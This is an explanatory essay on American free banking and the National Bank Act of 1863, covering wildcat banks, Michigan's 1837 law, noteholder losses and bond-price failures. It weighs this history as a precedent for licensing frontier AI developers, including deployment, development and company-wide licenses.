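# The National Bank Act of 1863 as a precedent for licensing frontier AI developers

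## How private banknotes worked, and what an AI license would be

Before the Civil War, most American paper money consisted of notes that private banks issued under state law. Congress replaced them with standard notes backed by federal bonds through the National Bank Act, whose first version President Abraham Lincoln signed on February 25, 1863. Federally chartered banks issued the new notes, and a new official, the Comptroller of the Currency, was responsible for chartering those banks and sending examiners into them.

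Some writers on AI policy want government to treat the companies that build the most capable AI systems in a similar way, requiring them to get a license and supervising them afterward. Two disputes affect how far the banking history supports this proposal. Historians disagree about how unreliable private banknotes were, and policy writers disagree about whether licensing would make AI safer or mostly protect the leading companies from competition.

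These writers draw on banking partly because modern supervision developed there. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, wants AI overseen by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion to act on it, a combination he traces to bank oversight. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats finance as a more useful comparison than nuclear power, even though a reactor looks more like a potential catastrophe. Recent events have also made licensing a practical question. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to remove public access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and the White House then pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government has since lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration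 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), objects that no statute explicitly authorizes such control.

People have looked back to these banks when considering earlier technologies too. Dwyer's *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States* (1996) compared their notes with proposals for electronic money on the internet. The Act itself is still in force and still disputed. Duke University's *Why the OCC’s Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026) describes an unusual coalition of community banks and Wall Street banks that accuses the Comptroller's office of stretching the law to charter cryptocurrency firms.

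### A banknote as a private debt

A banknote of the 1840s was a named bank's printed promise to pay the bearer a stated sum in specie (gold or silver coin) on demand. Exchanging the note for coin was called redemption. People used notes much as they later used checks, but Dwyer points out that a check is the obligation of the customer who writes it, while a note was the obligation of the bank. A note could also pass through many hands before anyone redeemed it. Because it had no central bank or government insurance behind it, its value ultimately depended on the bank's assets.

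Dwyer gives a simplified balance sheet for a bank of the period:

| Assets | Amount | Liabilities | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds deposited with the state | $50,000 | Notes | $50,000 |
| Loans to stockholders | $15,000 | Equity capital | $50,000 |
| Specie | $5,000 | | |
| Other loans | $30,000 | | |
| Total | $100,000 | Total | $100,000 |

This bank owes $50,000 to the holders of its notes and keeps a tenth of that sum in coin. Most of its other assets earn interest, while the notes pay none, so the bank earns more the longer its notes stay in circulation and the less coin it has to hold. The owners have invested less than it appears, because the $15,000 of "loans to stockholders" represents shares they have agreed to buy but not yet paid for.

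Suppose that people holding $6,000 of notes arrive on the same morning. The bank's assets are worth twice its notes, but it cannot pay everyone until it has collected some loans or sold other assets. A run starts because anyone who expects this has good reason to come early.

A sound bank redeemed its notes at its own counter for their full face value, or par. Farther away, a note usually brought less, and the percentage missing was called the discount. Suppose a merchant in New York City accepted a $10 note from an Indiana bank for goods priced at $10, when the city's dealers quoted such notes at a 3% discount. A dealer would give the merchant $10 × (1 − 0.03) = $9.70 in coin, which is 30 cents short. The merchant could instead send the note to Indiana and receive the full $10, but would have to pay to transport it and wait for the money.

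The option of returning a note to its issuing bank limited ordinary discounts. Citing earlier research, Dwyer reports that the discount usually matched the cost of transport plus the interest lost while the note traveled. A 3% discount was therefore not in itself a sign of trouble at the bank, though a larger one could be. Notes from new banks, which had no record of paying, traded lower on average, and notes from banks that seemed likely to fail traded lower still.

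Printers sold lists of current discounts, known as banknote reporters. In 1842 a $1 note from a Tennessee bank fetched 80 cents in Philadelphia and one from an Illinois bank only 50 cents, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The State and National Banking Eras* (2016). Transporting notes between Illinois and Philadelphia can hardly have cost half their value, so most of the Illinois discount must reflect doubt about the banks. But 1842 fell within the long depression that followed the panic of 1837, so its prices are a poor guide to a normal year.

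### Who could open a bank

A charter is the legal grant that creates a bank and defines what it may do. Before 1837, investors who wanted a bank with limited liability and the right to issue notes had to persuade a state legislature to pass a special act for them. Legislators were supposed to keep reckless promoters away from the public. *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (Bodenhorn 2004) reports that the New York Assembly received 535 petitions for bank charters between 1830 and 1837. Committees turned them into 236 bills, the Assembly passed 134, and the Senate passed 53 of those, about one for every ten petitions.

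Because the state kept banks scarce, charters were valuable, and promoters bribed legislators to get them, usually by promising free shares if the bill passed. In 1821 New York tried to stop this by requiring a two-thirds majority in both houses, but critics replied that promoters would just persuade more legislators. The governing party also handed out bank shares as rewards. Five hundred people subscribed for shares in the Jefferson County Bank, but by the time of an official investigation, 36 men held all 12,000 shares.

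Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for twenty years, as a largely private corporation with the federal government as its main client. It had no power to regulate other banks, but Hill explains in *The Second Bank of the United States* that it had a network that grew to 25 branches and a constant inflow of state bank notes. When its managers wanted to slow the growth of credit, they presented those notes to the state banks for coin, which forced the banks to issue fewer notes. Around 1819, the Second Bank's demands for coin pushed many state banks into bankruptcy and deepened a depression.

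President Andrew Jackson thought the Second Bank gave a few private citizens too much power. He vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and began moving the government's deposits to state banks in 1833. After the federal charter expired in 1836, no one had the reach to return notes to their issuers in bulk, and no federal official oversaw the banks that issued them. From then until the Civil War, paper currency consisted almost entirely of notes from state-chartered banks. The Cato Institute says it consisted entirely of these, but the Philadelphia Fed also mentions notes from railroads and from a Delaware River bridge company that passed as money.

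Demand for banks rose just as people lost patience with the charter trade. Michigan passed the first free banking law in 1837, and New York followed in 1838. "Free" meant that anyone who met the statute's conditions could open a bank, and no legislature or official could refuse them. The conditions were fairly demanding. Founders had to raise a minimum capital and deposit bonds with a state authority, which signed the notes and handed them over for the bank to issue. The bank had to redeem its notes at par on demand, publish regular reports and keep to a single office. If it refused to pay, a noteholder could file a formal protest. After a grace period, the authority closed the bank and sold the bonds to pay the noteholders.

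Rockoff (1974), in *The Free Banking Era*, identified a drawback of open entry. Under the old system, a promoter needed the legislature's cooperation to start a wildcat bank, which issued notes he did not intend to redeem. Under a free banking law, he only had to satisfy the law's conditions, so preventing wildcat banks depended on how well the state had drafted and enforced those conditions. Michigan's early law, which accepted mortgages on land as security, became the notorious failure.

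Many state banks were not free banks. Eighteen states had passed free banking laws by 1860, but eight of them had very little free banking. Legislatures also kept granting special charters. Jaremski and Rousseau (2012), in *Banks, Free Banks, and U.S. Economic Growth*, count 861 free banks and 858 new charter banks after 1837, and the older charter banks were still operating. The charter banks clustered in the Northeast, while about half of the free banks were in the Midwest. In Indiana and Tennessee, the state itself owned banks. Weber (2006), in *New Evidence on State Banking Before the Civil War*, adds that states also differed on whether a bank could open branches. A failure rate for free banks, or for Michigan, therefore doesn't describe American banknotes in general.

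The change to a federal currency took several years. The dates of the Acts come from the OCC's *Founding of the National Banking System*, a history by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency:

- **1837:** Michigan passes the first free banking law, a year after the Second Bank's federal charter ends. A financial panic makes banks across the country stop redeeming notes.
- **1863:** Lincoln signs the National Currency Act, the original name of what people now call the National Bank Act.
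- **1864:** Congress passes an expanded and redrafted version in June.
- **1865:** Congress passes a 10% tax on state bank notes in March.
- **1866:** The tax takes effect.

Histories that date the end of free banking to 1865 use the year the tax passed, but noteholders would have noticed the change somewhat later.

### What an AI license could cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. It trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through specialized computers to adjust the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the United States had five to ten such companies. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, and includes the Chinese companies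 DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others at the frontier.

It is harder to define in law where the frontier begins. The Center for American Progress defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a highly capable general model that could pose severe risks to public safety. A model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer meets the first definition, but it is no less dangerous than it was, so it may still meet the second.

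Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (weights) so that anyone can copy and run them. Others keep the weights on their own machines and let customers use the model through a chat window or an API, which lets other software send it requests. A bank got its note back when it redeemed it, but a developer cannot recover weights that strangers have copied. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists this among the places where analogies from older industries fail.

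A license here means official permission to do something that would be illegal without it. Officials can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. An AI license could apply to releasing a model, to training one, or to the company itself.

A developer would need a **license to deploy** before offering a finished model to users. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to drug regulation, which lets a company sell a product only after proper testing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats API access and the release of weights as separate decisions within this license. The separation makes sense because a developer can shut off an API but cannot recall weights that have been downloaded. The American restrictions of June 2026 applied at this stage, since they governed who could use models that already existed.

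A **license to develop** would apply before a company starts a training run. Anderljung and colleagues say it could complement control over release, because thieves may steal a model before its release and the developer's staff may use it for months before any customer does. Officials could require protection against theft and a risk assessment in advance. Nuclear law has a similar arrangement, with a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it.

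The difficulty is deciding which training runs count. Most proposals have used a threshold of computing power. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in the same month as the veto, almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

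Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company. Their rules would apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research, for example, passed a set figure, and would cover matters not tied to a single model, such as the handling of secret methods or sabotage by insiders. They leave open how strict the rules should be, so their proposal does not amount to licensing. If it also required prior permission, it would become a **license for the company as a whole**. Wills combines elements of both approaches. He would have the law forbid training above a computing threshold unless the developer submitted to supervision, and supervisors could revoke its license in extreme cases.

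A bank charter most resembles the company license, because it covered the bank's whole business and no official approved individual loans. The free banking laws also controlled the product itself. A bank could issue only notes that the state authority had signed, and the authority signed them only against bonds it already held.

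## The case that federal law ended a disorderly currency

According to the traditional account, private banks issued money that was unsafe and awkward to use, and Congress fixed this with a uniform national currency. The leading supporters of the 1863 legislation were President Lincoln, his Treasury secretary, Salmon P. Chase, and Senator John Sherman of Ohio. Under their plan, as the OCC describes it in a history of its own founding, every national bank would follow the same rules and issue notes of the same design, differing only in the bank's name and its officers' signatures. The Treasury needed buyers for its war bonds, but the three men also wanted a system that would help hold the country together long after the war.

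The OCC considers the division between regions the biggest problem the state banks caused. Travelers had to change their notes for local money at each destination, usually at a loss, which discouraged trade and travel between states. The OCC adds that this made people more likely to think of themselves as citizens of a state or region than of the United States. Federal Reserve History's *National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864* likewise reports that people in other states often took a bank's notes only at a discount, if at all. The effect on trade could at least be measured in principle, but the OCC offers no evidence that discounts on banknotes weakened anyone's attachment to the Union.

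Later historians were harsher about the banks themselves. John Jay Knox, a former Comptroller, wrote in 1900 that Indiana had once had a system "so vicious" that its banks "bankrupted nearly the whole people." Chabot and Moul use the line as the epigraph to *Bank Panics, Government Guarantees, and the Long-Run Size of the Financial Sector*. Bray Hammond concluded in his influential 1957 history that people in states that prohibited banking had been better off than people in Michigan, Wisconsin, Indiana and Illinois. In *Illinois Free Banking Experience*, Economopoulos (1988) summarizes these accounts as stories of frequent panics, unscrupulous free bankers and large losses to noteholders.

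The view is still common among officials. Brainard (2021), then a Federal Reserve governor, called the period "notorious for inefficiency, fraud, and instability in the payments system" in her speech *Private Money and Central Bank Money as Payments Go Digital*. Two weeks later Senator Elizabeth Warren told a hearing that banks had issued wildcat notes "without any underlying assets," a remark the Cato Institute quotes and rebuts. *Taming Wildcat Stablecoins*, by the economists Gary Gorton and Jeffery Zhang, also compares the banknotes of that period to stablecoins, which are privately issued digital coins meant to keep a fixed value.

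These people make different claims. Warren's is hard to defend unless a great many banks issued notes with nothing backing them. Gorton's argument is about the effort of telling good notes from bad, so it could be right even if nearly every bank was honest.

### Michigan, 1837 to 1839

The best-known stories of fraud come from Michigan, which became a state in 1837 during a land boom. *The Michigan Free Bank Experience* (Dove, Pecquet and Thies, 2014) reports that federal offices sold 8.3 million acres there in the 1830s, up from 0.4 million in the 1820s, and that most of the buyers were speculators. Credit tightened in 1836, and Detroit's banks began turning away even their best borrowers. *'Old Wild Cat Times'* (Anbender, 2024) repeats a local story that two mill owners came up with the idea for the state's banking law after failing to get a bank loan to buy wheat.

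The law took effect on March 15, 1837. Any twelve landowners could apply to open a bank with at least $50,000 of capital, and they were supposed to have 30% of it on hand in coin when the bank opened. As security for the notes, the state accepted mortgages on Michigan land and personal bonds, which were only written guarantees from residents who owned land. Rockoff describes how a promoter could mortgage a worthless plot, have friends certify that it was valuable, and exchange the mortgage for a mass of banknotes.

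Then the panic of 1837 reached the state. New York's banks stopped redeeming notes on May 10, and Detroit's banks did the same soon after the news arrived a week later. On June 22 the legislature passed a law letting Michigan's banks refuse to redeem notes in coin until May 16, 1838. As the Cato Institute points out, the law also covered free banks that opened in the meantime, although none yet existed. A new bank could therefore issue notes for most of a year before any holder could force it to redeem them.

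At the end of December the legislature created three bank commissioners to inspect every bank at least once every three months. One of them, Alpheus Felch, had been among only four legislators to vote against the law. Dwyer quotes the commissioners' report on the Jackson County Bank, where a teller showed them nine boxes that supposedly held $1,000 each. The teller opened one, and it was full of silver half dollars. A commissioner then chose another and found a layer of silver on top of lead and nails. The other seven were the same, except that one had broken window glass under the silver. The bank also recorded customers' names in pencil and their balances in ink, which would have made it easy to reassign a balance to someone else.

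Some bankers had real coin but shared it. The commissioners complained that gold and silver "flew about the country with the celerity of magic," and on one tour they saw the same coins at three banks. Bankers would ask a commissioner where he was going next and send the coin ahead, Anbender writes, so Felch began naming one town and riding to another. Much of this comes from Felch's recollections, published in 1880, and from newspapers looking back half a century, so the stories may have been embellished. Newspapers also claimed that promoters had invented whole towns to use as security, but Anbender found that one of these towns, Sharon, still exists and that another seems to have been an honest plan that failed.

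A court case from the time is better evidence. *Bank Commissioners v. The Bank of Brest* (USGenWeb Archives, 2008), a transcript of the original report, records that Felch examined the bank on August 2, 1838 and found $9,754.92 in specie. When he returned on August 11, he found $138.89. The bank's debts had not fallen to match, and agents in New York and elsewhere held about $44,000 of its notes without having given adequate security for them. On August 14 the directors resolved that the bank could not redeem all its notes on demand, and the next day they signed its assets over to a trustee of their choosing. The bank admitted all these facts but denied that it was insolvent. The judge disagreed, granted the state's request for a receiver for the bank's property, and said that the transfer to the trustee was an attempt to evade the law. The report does not explain where the specie went, but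 the bank had probably borrowed it, since the reserve fell by nearly 99% in nine days.

Dwyer's figures for the number of banks in Michigan are estimates, because even the commissioners were unsure how many had opened:

| Date | Banks in Michigan |
|---|---|
| January 1837 | 9 |
| December 1837 | 18 |
| February 1838 | 40 |
| September 1839 | 9 |

Many banks closed once people could again demand coin for their notes. Merchants sent couriers to country banks with bundles of notes to redeem, and twelve banks shut in one quarter of 1838.

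Noteholders lost a great deal, though nobody knows exactly how much. A report by the state's attorney general suggests that about $2 million of free bank notes were outstanding toward the end of 1839 and that the banks redeemed them at about 39 cents on the dollar. Dwyer estimates from this that noteholders lost $1 million to $1.2 million in total, which is about 60% of the notes still outstanding, or about 30% of the $4 million the banks were authorized to issue.

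Dove and his coauthors think wildcat bankers caused only part of this. They call a bank a wildcat if it met at least two of three conditions: it issued a large amount of notes, the commissioners closed it very early, or there is no sign that its notes passed at par within the state. About a dozen banks qualify. They estimate that people holding wildcat notes at the end of 1837 could expect to lose about half the notes' value, compared with less than 1% for people holding the notes of Michigan's other free banks. About half of the failed banks in receivership seemed to have enough assets to pay everyone they owed.

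The receivers could not finish collecting what borrowers owed the banks, because the legislature annulled the banking law in 1842 and the state's supreme court ruled in 1844 that it had been unconstitutional from the start. The mortgages became unenforceable and the notes became worthless, including those of banks that had been solvent. Dove and colleagues estimate that losses from the wildcats would otherwise have been only about $350,000.

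That figure is probably too low. It is based on the assumption that receivers would have recovered 67 cents per dollar on assets they rated "doubtful" and 33 cents on those they rated "bad," at a time when land in Detroit had fallen 80 or 90% in price. But the legal history shows that politicians and judges, as well as bankers, destroyed the value of Michigan's notes. This only partly helps defenders of state banking, since a supporter of federal law could answer that a currency should not depend on a state legislature that wants to relieve debtors.

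### The arithmetic of a wildcat bank

Michigan's security was unusually poor, but a promoter could also profit from ordinary government bonds if a state accepted them at more than their market price. Suppose a state's bonds sell for 70% of face value, but the banking authority accepts them at 100%. A promoter borrows $70,000, buys bonds with a face value of $100,000, and deposits them in exchange for $100,000 in notes. He spends the notes at par on coin and goods that he can resell, repays the loan, keeps $30,000 and leaves the state.

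When the noteholders ask for coin, the bank has none. The authority sells the bonds for $70,000 and pays the holders 70 cents on the dollar, so they lose the $30,000 that the promoter took.

His profit depends on the price at which people accept the notes:

| Price at which the notes pass | Promoter receives | Cost of bonds | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of face value | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
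| 90% | $90,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| 70% | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |

A suspicious public could therefore put the promoter out of business. A competent official could do the same by valuing the bonds at their market price, since the promoter would then receive only $70,000 in notes and gain nothing. In Michigan, where the security might cost almost nothing, the promoter could keep nearly the full value of the notes.

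Rockoff also describes a subtler scheme, in which the bonds are worth more than the notes. A promoter pays $104 for bonds that secure $100 of notes, and the bank survives for a year. He receives $100 from the notes, $6 of interest on the bonds, and the $4 left over when the authority sells the bonds and pays the noteholders. His total is $110, a profit of $6. The noteholders get their money back after a delay, unless the bonds have fallen in price.

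Rockoff's clearest real example of the simple version comes from Minnesota. After passing a free banking law in 1858, the state let banks deposit bonds it was issuing to help railroads. A legal dispute and talk of repudiation made these bonds almost worthless in the market. The banking official kept accepting them at 95% of face value because marking them down might have looked like the state disowning its own debt. But such cases seem to have been rare. Dwyer reports that later researchers found officials valued bonds at the lower of par and market value everywhere except in New York from 1838 to 1840, which is hard to reconcile with Rockoff's account of Minnesota.

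### Counting notes and counterfeits

Even without wildcat banks, there were many different notes. *Cryptocurrency Crashes Recall the Wild Days of “Free Banking”* (Harrison 2022), an interview with the Stanford economist Chenzi Xu, puts the number of private banks on the eve of the Civil War at 1,600, each with its own currency. The OCC refers to "thousands" of banks, which is true only if it includes banks that had already closed, since the Cato Institute counts about 2,450 state banks founded between 1790 and 1863. If each of Xu's 1,600 banks had issued five denominations, a shopkeeper could in theory have seen 8,000 designs, although most notes circulated fairly close to the bank that issued them.

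Some designs were nearly the same because banks outsourced their printing to a few large firms, mostly on the East Coast, which reused pictures for different customers. Anbender notes that this made counterfeiting easier. In October 1854 a Detroit newspaper complained that the $5 notes of a bank in Lafayette, Indiana, came from the same plate as those of a bank in Ann Arbor, with only the place name changed, and called this a fraud. But both banks were real, and a person who confused them would have lost only 2 or 3% when depositing the note.

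Historians who wanted to show that the currency was chaotic have often counted the counterfeits and failed banks in banknote reporters, the printed lists of discounts. Rockoff explains that these counts are too high because publishers kept listing bad notes for years after they had left circulation, in case someone had saved a stack and tried to pass them again. He compared two issues from the same publisher, dated November 1843 and December 1846, and found that more than 90% of the banks listed as broken, closed or fraudulent in the later issue had already been in the earlier one. The lists also left out any counterfeits that nobody had noticed. A count of entries therefore shows roughly how many fakes a careful merchant had to know about, but not what share of the notes in an ordinary till were fake.

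### Why good notes could be costly too

A better argument for a uniform currency starts from the merchant's need to know about all those fakes. Under what Gorton calls the "no questions asked" principle, money works properly only when a seller can accept it at face value without asking who issued it. He quotes the economist David Ricardo, who observed that everyone has to use money but most people are "no way qualified to ascertain the solidity of different banks." Ricardo thought that laborers, women and people on limited incomes often suffered severely when country banks failed.

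A shopkeeper who is offered a $5 note from a bank she doesn't know has to decide whether the note is genuine, whether the bank is still open and paying coin, and how much to discount the note for the bank's distance. If one note in 500 is bad and each takes 30 seconds to check, she has to spend more than four hours checking 500 notes to find the bad one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a currency can waste people's time even if hardly any banks fail. Her checking would keep her losses from bad notes small, so a low loss rate doesn't prove that the currency was easy to use.

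She could also refuse the note. According to Harrison, Xu thinks people often did this when they couldn't verify a note's value, which made it harder to trade or travel within the country. No estimate of noteholders' losses includes the sales that were lost this way. In November 1837, brokers in Buffalo bought the notes of Michigan's chartered banks at a discount but would not buy those of its free banks at any price. Their refusal protected people in Buffalo from wildcat banks but also shut out the honest free banks.

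Bank notes also raised a question of fairness, because a merchant who heard that a bank was in trouble had a reason to pass its notes to somebody who hadn't. Dwyer acknowledges this incentive but says there is no evidence on how often people acted on it.

Rockoff accepts that judging private notes took work, and he gives a rough sign that people tried to avoid using them. Coin outside the Treasury fell from 41% of the money supply in 1859 to 15% twenty-five years later, under the national system. The inconvenience of private notes can explain only some of that drop, because banking changed in many other ways in those years.

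He doubts the burden did much harm to the economy. When he was writing, in 1974, a merchant who took a check also had to judge whether it was good, and nobody thought checks were holding back national income. The comparison is reasonable for merchants dealing with regular customers, but it works less well for strangers. A shopkeeper in 1974 who didn't trust a stranger's check could ask for Federal Reserve notes, while one in 1850 could only ask for coin, which was heavy and attractive to thieves.

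### What would have to be true

Michigan's wildcat banks were gone by 1839, more than twenty years before Lincoln signed the Act. Their failure shows that a badly designed system of private money can collapse quickly, but not that the currency of 1863 needed replacing. It needed replacing only if discounts, refusals and counterfeits were still costing people a significant amount in the early 1860s, even though railroads had by then made it much cheaper to return a note to the bank that issued it for redemption.

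For the traditional view to hold, these costs must also have come from private issue itself. If most of them came from state laws that kept each bank to one office or let it deposit poor security, the states could have changed those laws, as New York did in 1840 when it stopped accepting bonds for more than their market price. That view is much stronger if there was a problem the states could not have fixed separately, such as a seller's need to know about the banks and laws of every other state.

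Gorton's argument depends on people having actually stopped asking questions about their money once they had national notes, and on the time and trade they gained having outweighed any harm the new system did them. It does not depend on there having been many wildcat banks or large losses, or on Chase and Sherman having had any particular motive.

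## The case that the disorder was exaggerated and partly caused by state rules

For decades, historians told stories about wildcat banks without trying to add up what noteholders had lost, until Rockoff did so in 1974. He estimated that free banks' noteholders lost about $1.85 million from the first free banking law through 1860. Michigan accounted for $1 million of this, New York for about $395,000 and Indiana for about $228,000. Where he had to make arbitrary adjustments, he chose methods that tended to raise the estimate.

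Noteholders' total losses from free bank failures were far below what people had supposed. Jay Cooke, the banker who sold the Union's war bonds to the public, had estimated losses on all bank notes at $50 million a year. His figure includes chartered banks as well as free ones, but it would mean noteholders lost the equivalent of 12% of the country's total bank capital each year. Rockoff thought that all the free bank failures up to 1860 had probably cost noteholders less than inflation of 2% would have in 1860 alone.

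In *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era*, Rolnick and Weber (1983) collected figures for individual banks from state auditors' reports. They chose New York for its good reputation, Minnesota for its bad one, and Wisconsin and Indiana because free banking there had gone well in some years and badly in others. Michigan was another obvious candidate, but a fire had destroyed its bank commissioners' records.

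They also counted a closed bank as a failure only if its noteholders got less than par. A bank that redeemed all its notes and then went out of business had cost noteholders nothing.

Economopoulos later applied their method to Illinois, which they had left out. Jaremski's *Free Bank Failures* (2010) used annual balance sheets for almost every bank of the period to study free banks in all the states.

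| Study | State and years | Free banks | Closed | Failed to pay notes in full | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockoff | All free banking states, to 1860 | – | – | – | $1.85 million |
| Rolnick and Weber | New York, 1838–63 | 449 | 36% | 8% | $597,000 |
| | Wisconsin, 1852–63 | 140 | 56% | 26% | $503,000 |
| | Indiana, 1852–63 | 104 | 86% | 31% | $374,000 |
| | Minnesota, 1858–62 | 16 | 69% | 56% | $165,000 |
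| | Four states together | 709 | 48% | 15% | $1.6 million |
| Economopoulos | Illinois, 1851–63 | 141 | 83% | 65% | $3.5 million |
| Jaremski | All free banking states, 1837–62 | 872 | – | Almost 30% | – |

The failure rates leave out banks whose redemption records are missing, most of them in Indiana. Rolnick and Weber allow for this by giving a range of $1.4 million to $2.1 million for the four states' losses.

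Most free banks also lasted longer than the stories suggest. In New York, Wisconsin and Indiana together, the average bank stayed open for 6.3 years, and only 14% lasted less than a year. In Indiana, however, half of the banks lasted a year or less.

The number of wildcat banks depends on the definition. The economist George Selgin, writing for the Cato Institute, reports careful estimates ranging from several dozen to 173, with no more than about 90 open in any one year. Even the highest figure is 7% of all state banks founded by 1863. But he says wildcat banks appeared only under free banking laws, and 173 would be 20% of the free banks.

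### What a failed bank's notes were worth

When a bank failed, its notes usually kept some value because the state held bonds that it could sell to pay the noteholders. The exception was Michigan, where failed banks' notes became worthless after the state supreme court struck down the banking law. Rolnick and Weber estimate that each dollar of a failed bank's notes lost 11 cents in Indiana before 1856, 24 cents in Wisconsin and about 26 cents in New York. The loss was 71 cents in Minnesota, which had accepted nearly worthless railroad bonds. Economopoulos puts the average loss in Illinois in 1861 at 33 cents, and the failed banks he lists there paid between 49 and 95 cents on the dollar.

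Most people did not know in advance which banks would fail, so Rolnick and Weber also calculated what a randomly chosen dollar of a state's notes would eventually pay. If half of a state's notes came from banks that later paid in full and half from banks that later paid 80 cents, the value would be 90 cents. In New York this value never fell below 99 cents. Wisconsin's lowest value was 88 cents, in January 1861, and Indiana's was 92 cents, in December 1853. Minnesota's was 50 cents or less until the summer of 1859.

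These estimates may be too high because some notes were probably redeemed at par after a bank's last report, and because noteholders sometimes recovered more from a bank's other assets or its stockholders. They may also be too low because they don't count the months people spent waiting for payment, or the losses of anyone who sold notes to a broker during a panic for less than the state eventually paid.

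### How falling bonds could close many banks at once

Bank failures came in clusters, which fraud by individual bankers does not easily explain. *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures* (Rolnick and Weber, 1982) attributes them to the bonds that states required as security. A bank had to redeem its notes on demand, but the bonds behind them would not mature for years, and their price could drop in the meantime.

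Suppose two banks each have $100,000 of assets, and the bonds they hold fall from 100 to 80:

| | Lending bank | Bond bank |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds, priced at 100 | $50,000 | $95,000 |
| Loans to customers | $45,000 | $0 |
| Specie | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Notes owed to the public | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Owners' capital | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Bonds, priced at 80 | $40,000 | $76,000 |
| All assets after the fall | $90,000 | $81,000 |
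| Left for owners after paying all notes | $40,000 | –$9,000 |

The owners of the bond bank started with only $10,000. They bought bonds, deposited them with the state in exchange for notes, used the notes to buy more bonds, and repeated this. Dwyer points out that such a bank was very profitable while it stayed open, since its owners collected interest on far more bonds than they could have bought with their own money. They had no reason to run away with the funds, so it was not a wildcat bank in the usual sense.

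After the price fall, the state requires each bank to deposit more bonds or hand back some of its notes. The lending bank is $10,000 short, but its borrowers can repay their loans in its own notes, which it can then return to the state. The bond bank is $14,000 short. It can buy back $5,000 of notes with its coin, but the other $9,000 would have to come from its owners, who will probably let the bank fail because their stake is already worthless.

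The first people to hear about the price fall have probably redeemed $5,000 of notes at par for the bank's coin, leaving $85,000 unpaid. The state then sells the bonds for $76,000, and the remaining noteholders get about 89 cents on the dollar. In many states noteholders could also sue the stockholders, who were liable for an extra sum up to the amount they had invested.

A fall in the price of one state's bonds hurt every bank that held them, whereas ordinary loans to different merchants would seldom all go bad in the same week. If several states sold failed banks' bonds at the same time, the price could drop further and bring down barely solvent banks.

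The rules for valuing bonds may have made this worse. States that accepted a bond at its market price or its par value, whichever was lower, discouraged wildcat promoters but also penalized banks for buying the safest bonds, which often sold above par. A bank could spend $110,000 on safe bonds with a face value of $100,000 and receive $100,000 in notes. If it spent the same amount on riskier bonds selling at par, it would receive $110,000 in notes. Dwyer suggests that this may be why banks in Illinois and Wisconsin held so many southern bonds.

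Rolnick and Weber tested their explanation by checking when banks had failed. According to Economopoulos, who summarizes their fuller 1984 study, they could date 96 of the 104 failures in their four states. Of these, 76 came while asset prices were falling. Only 11 fitted only the wildcat explanation, and two fitted both. This is strong evidence against widespread fraud, but it does not show that falling bond prices started each panic, because a panic could also lower bond prices.

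### Indiana in 1854

Indiana's panic seems to have begun with an Ohio law. According to Dwyer, many Indiana notes circulated in Ohio, partly because Ohio taxed its own banks heavily. In May 1854 Ohio banned the use of small notes from other states' banks, starting on October 1. People sent the notes back to Indiana for redemption, and its banks had to find coin to pay for them.

Indiana's own bonds made up about two-thirds of the security for the notes. Their price stayed above 96% of par until mid-August, three months after Ohio passed its law, then fell by about 10% over two months and reached its lowest point in December. Nothing else had happened to Indiana's debt that would explain the fall. Dwyer concludes that the loss of demand for the notes reduced demand for the bonds, the reverse of what Rolnick and Weber proposed. The bond deposit still spread the trouble, because every bank failure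 put more Indiana bonds up for sale.

Note prices in New York City show how frightened people were. In December 1853, dealers there took Indiana notes at a 1.5% discount. A year later, they discounted the notes of almost nine in ten Indiana free banks by at least 25%. The average loss at the banks known to have failed was only 12%, and no known loss exceeded 20%, so people who sold in December 1854 generally lost more than those who waited. Indiana's auditor, whom Rockoff quotes, thought the episode had shown the "safety and wisdom" of free banking despite the faults of the original law.

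### Illinois and Wisconsin in 1861

In 1861 the bonds did fall first. Illinois officials had worried about this for years. In February 1857 the state's bank commissioners warned that Missouri bonds secured more than two-thirds of Illinois bank notes. Missouri was considering a large increase in its debt, which the commissioners expected to push down the price of its bonds. The Illinois legislature responded by limiting notes to 90% of a bond's average price over the previous six months.

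This left a margin of only 10% against a fall in price. It also opened a loophole, because the average lagged behind the market. If a bond had sold at 100 for six months and suddenly dropped to 80, a bank could still receive close to 90 in notes for it.

According to the Cato Institute, by October 1860 the state's free banks had issued more than $11 million of notes and held less than $303,000 in coin, which is under three cents for each dollar of notes. Southern bonds made up 68% of the banks' security by Economopoulos's count and nearly 80% by the Cato Institute's. Tennessee bonds, which moved much like other southern bonds, fell 55% between June 1860 and June 1861 as the southern states seceded and war began.

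On November 19, 1860, soon after Lincoln's election, the commissioners told 22 banks to deposit more bonds. They later demanded the same of all but 17 of the state's banks. They put off selling the failed banks' bonds, fearing that sales would lower prices further, and let people exchange notes for bonds instead. Eighty-nine banks failed, and their noteholders lost about $3.46 million. That is nearly twice Rockoff's total for the whole country through 1860, so his figure is a poor guide to what free banking had cost by the time Congress replaced it.

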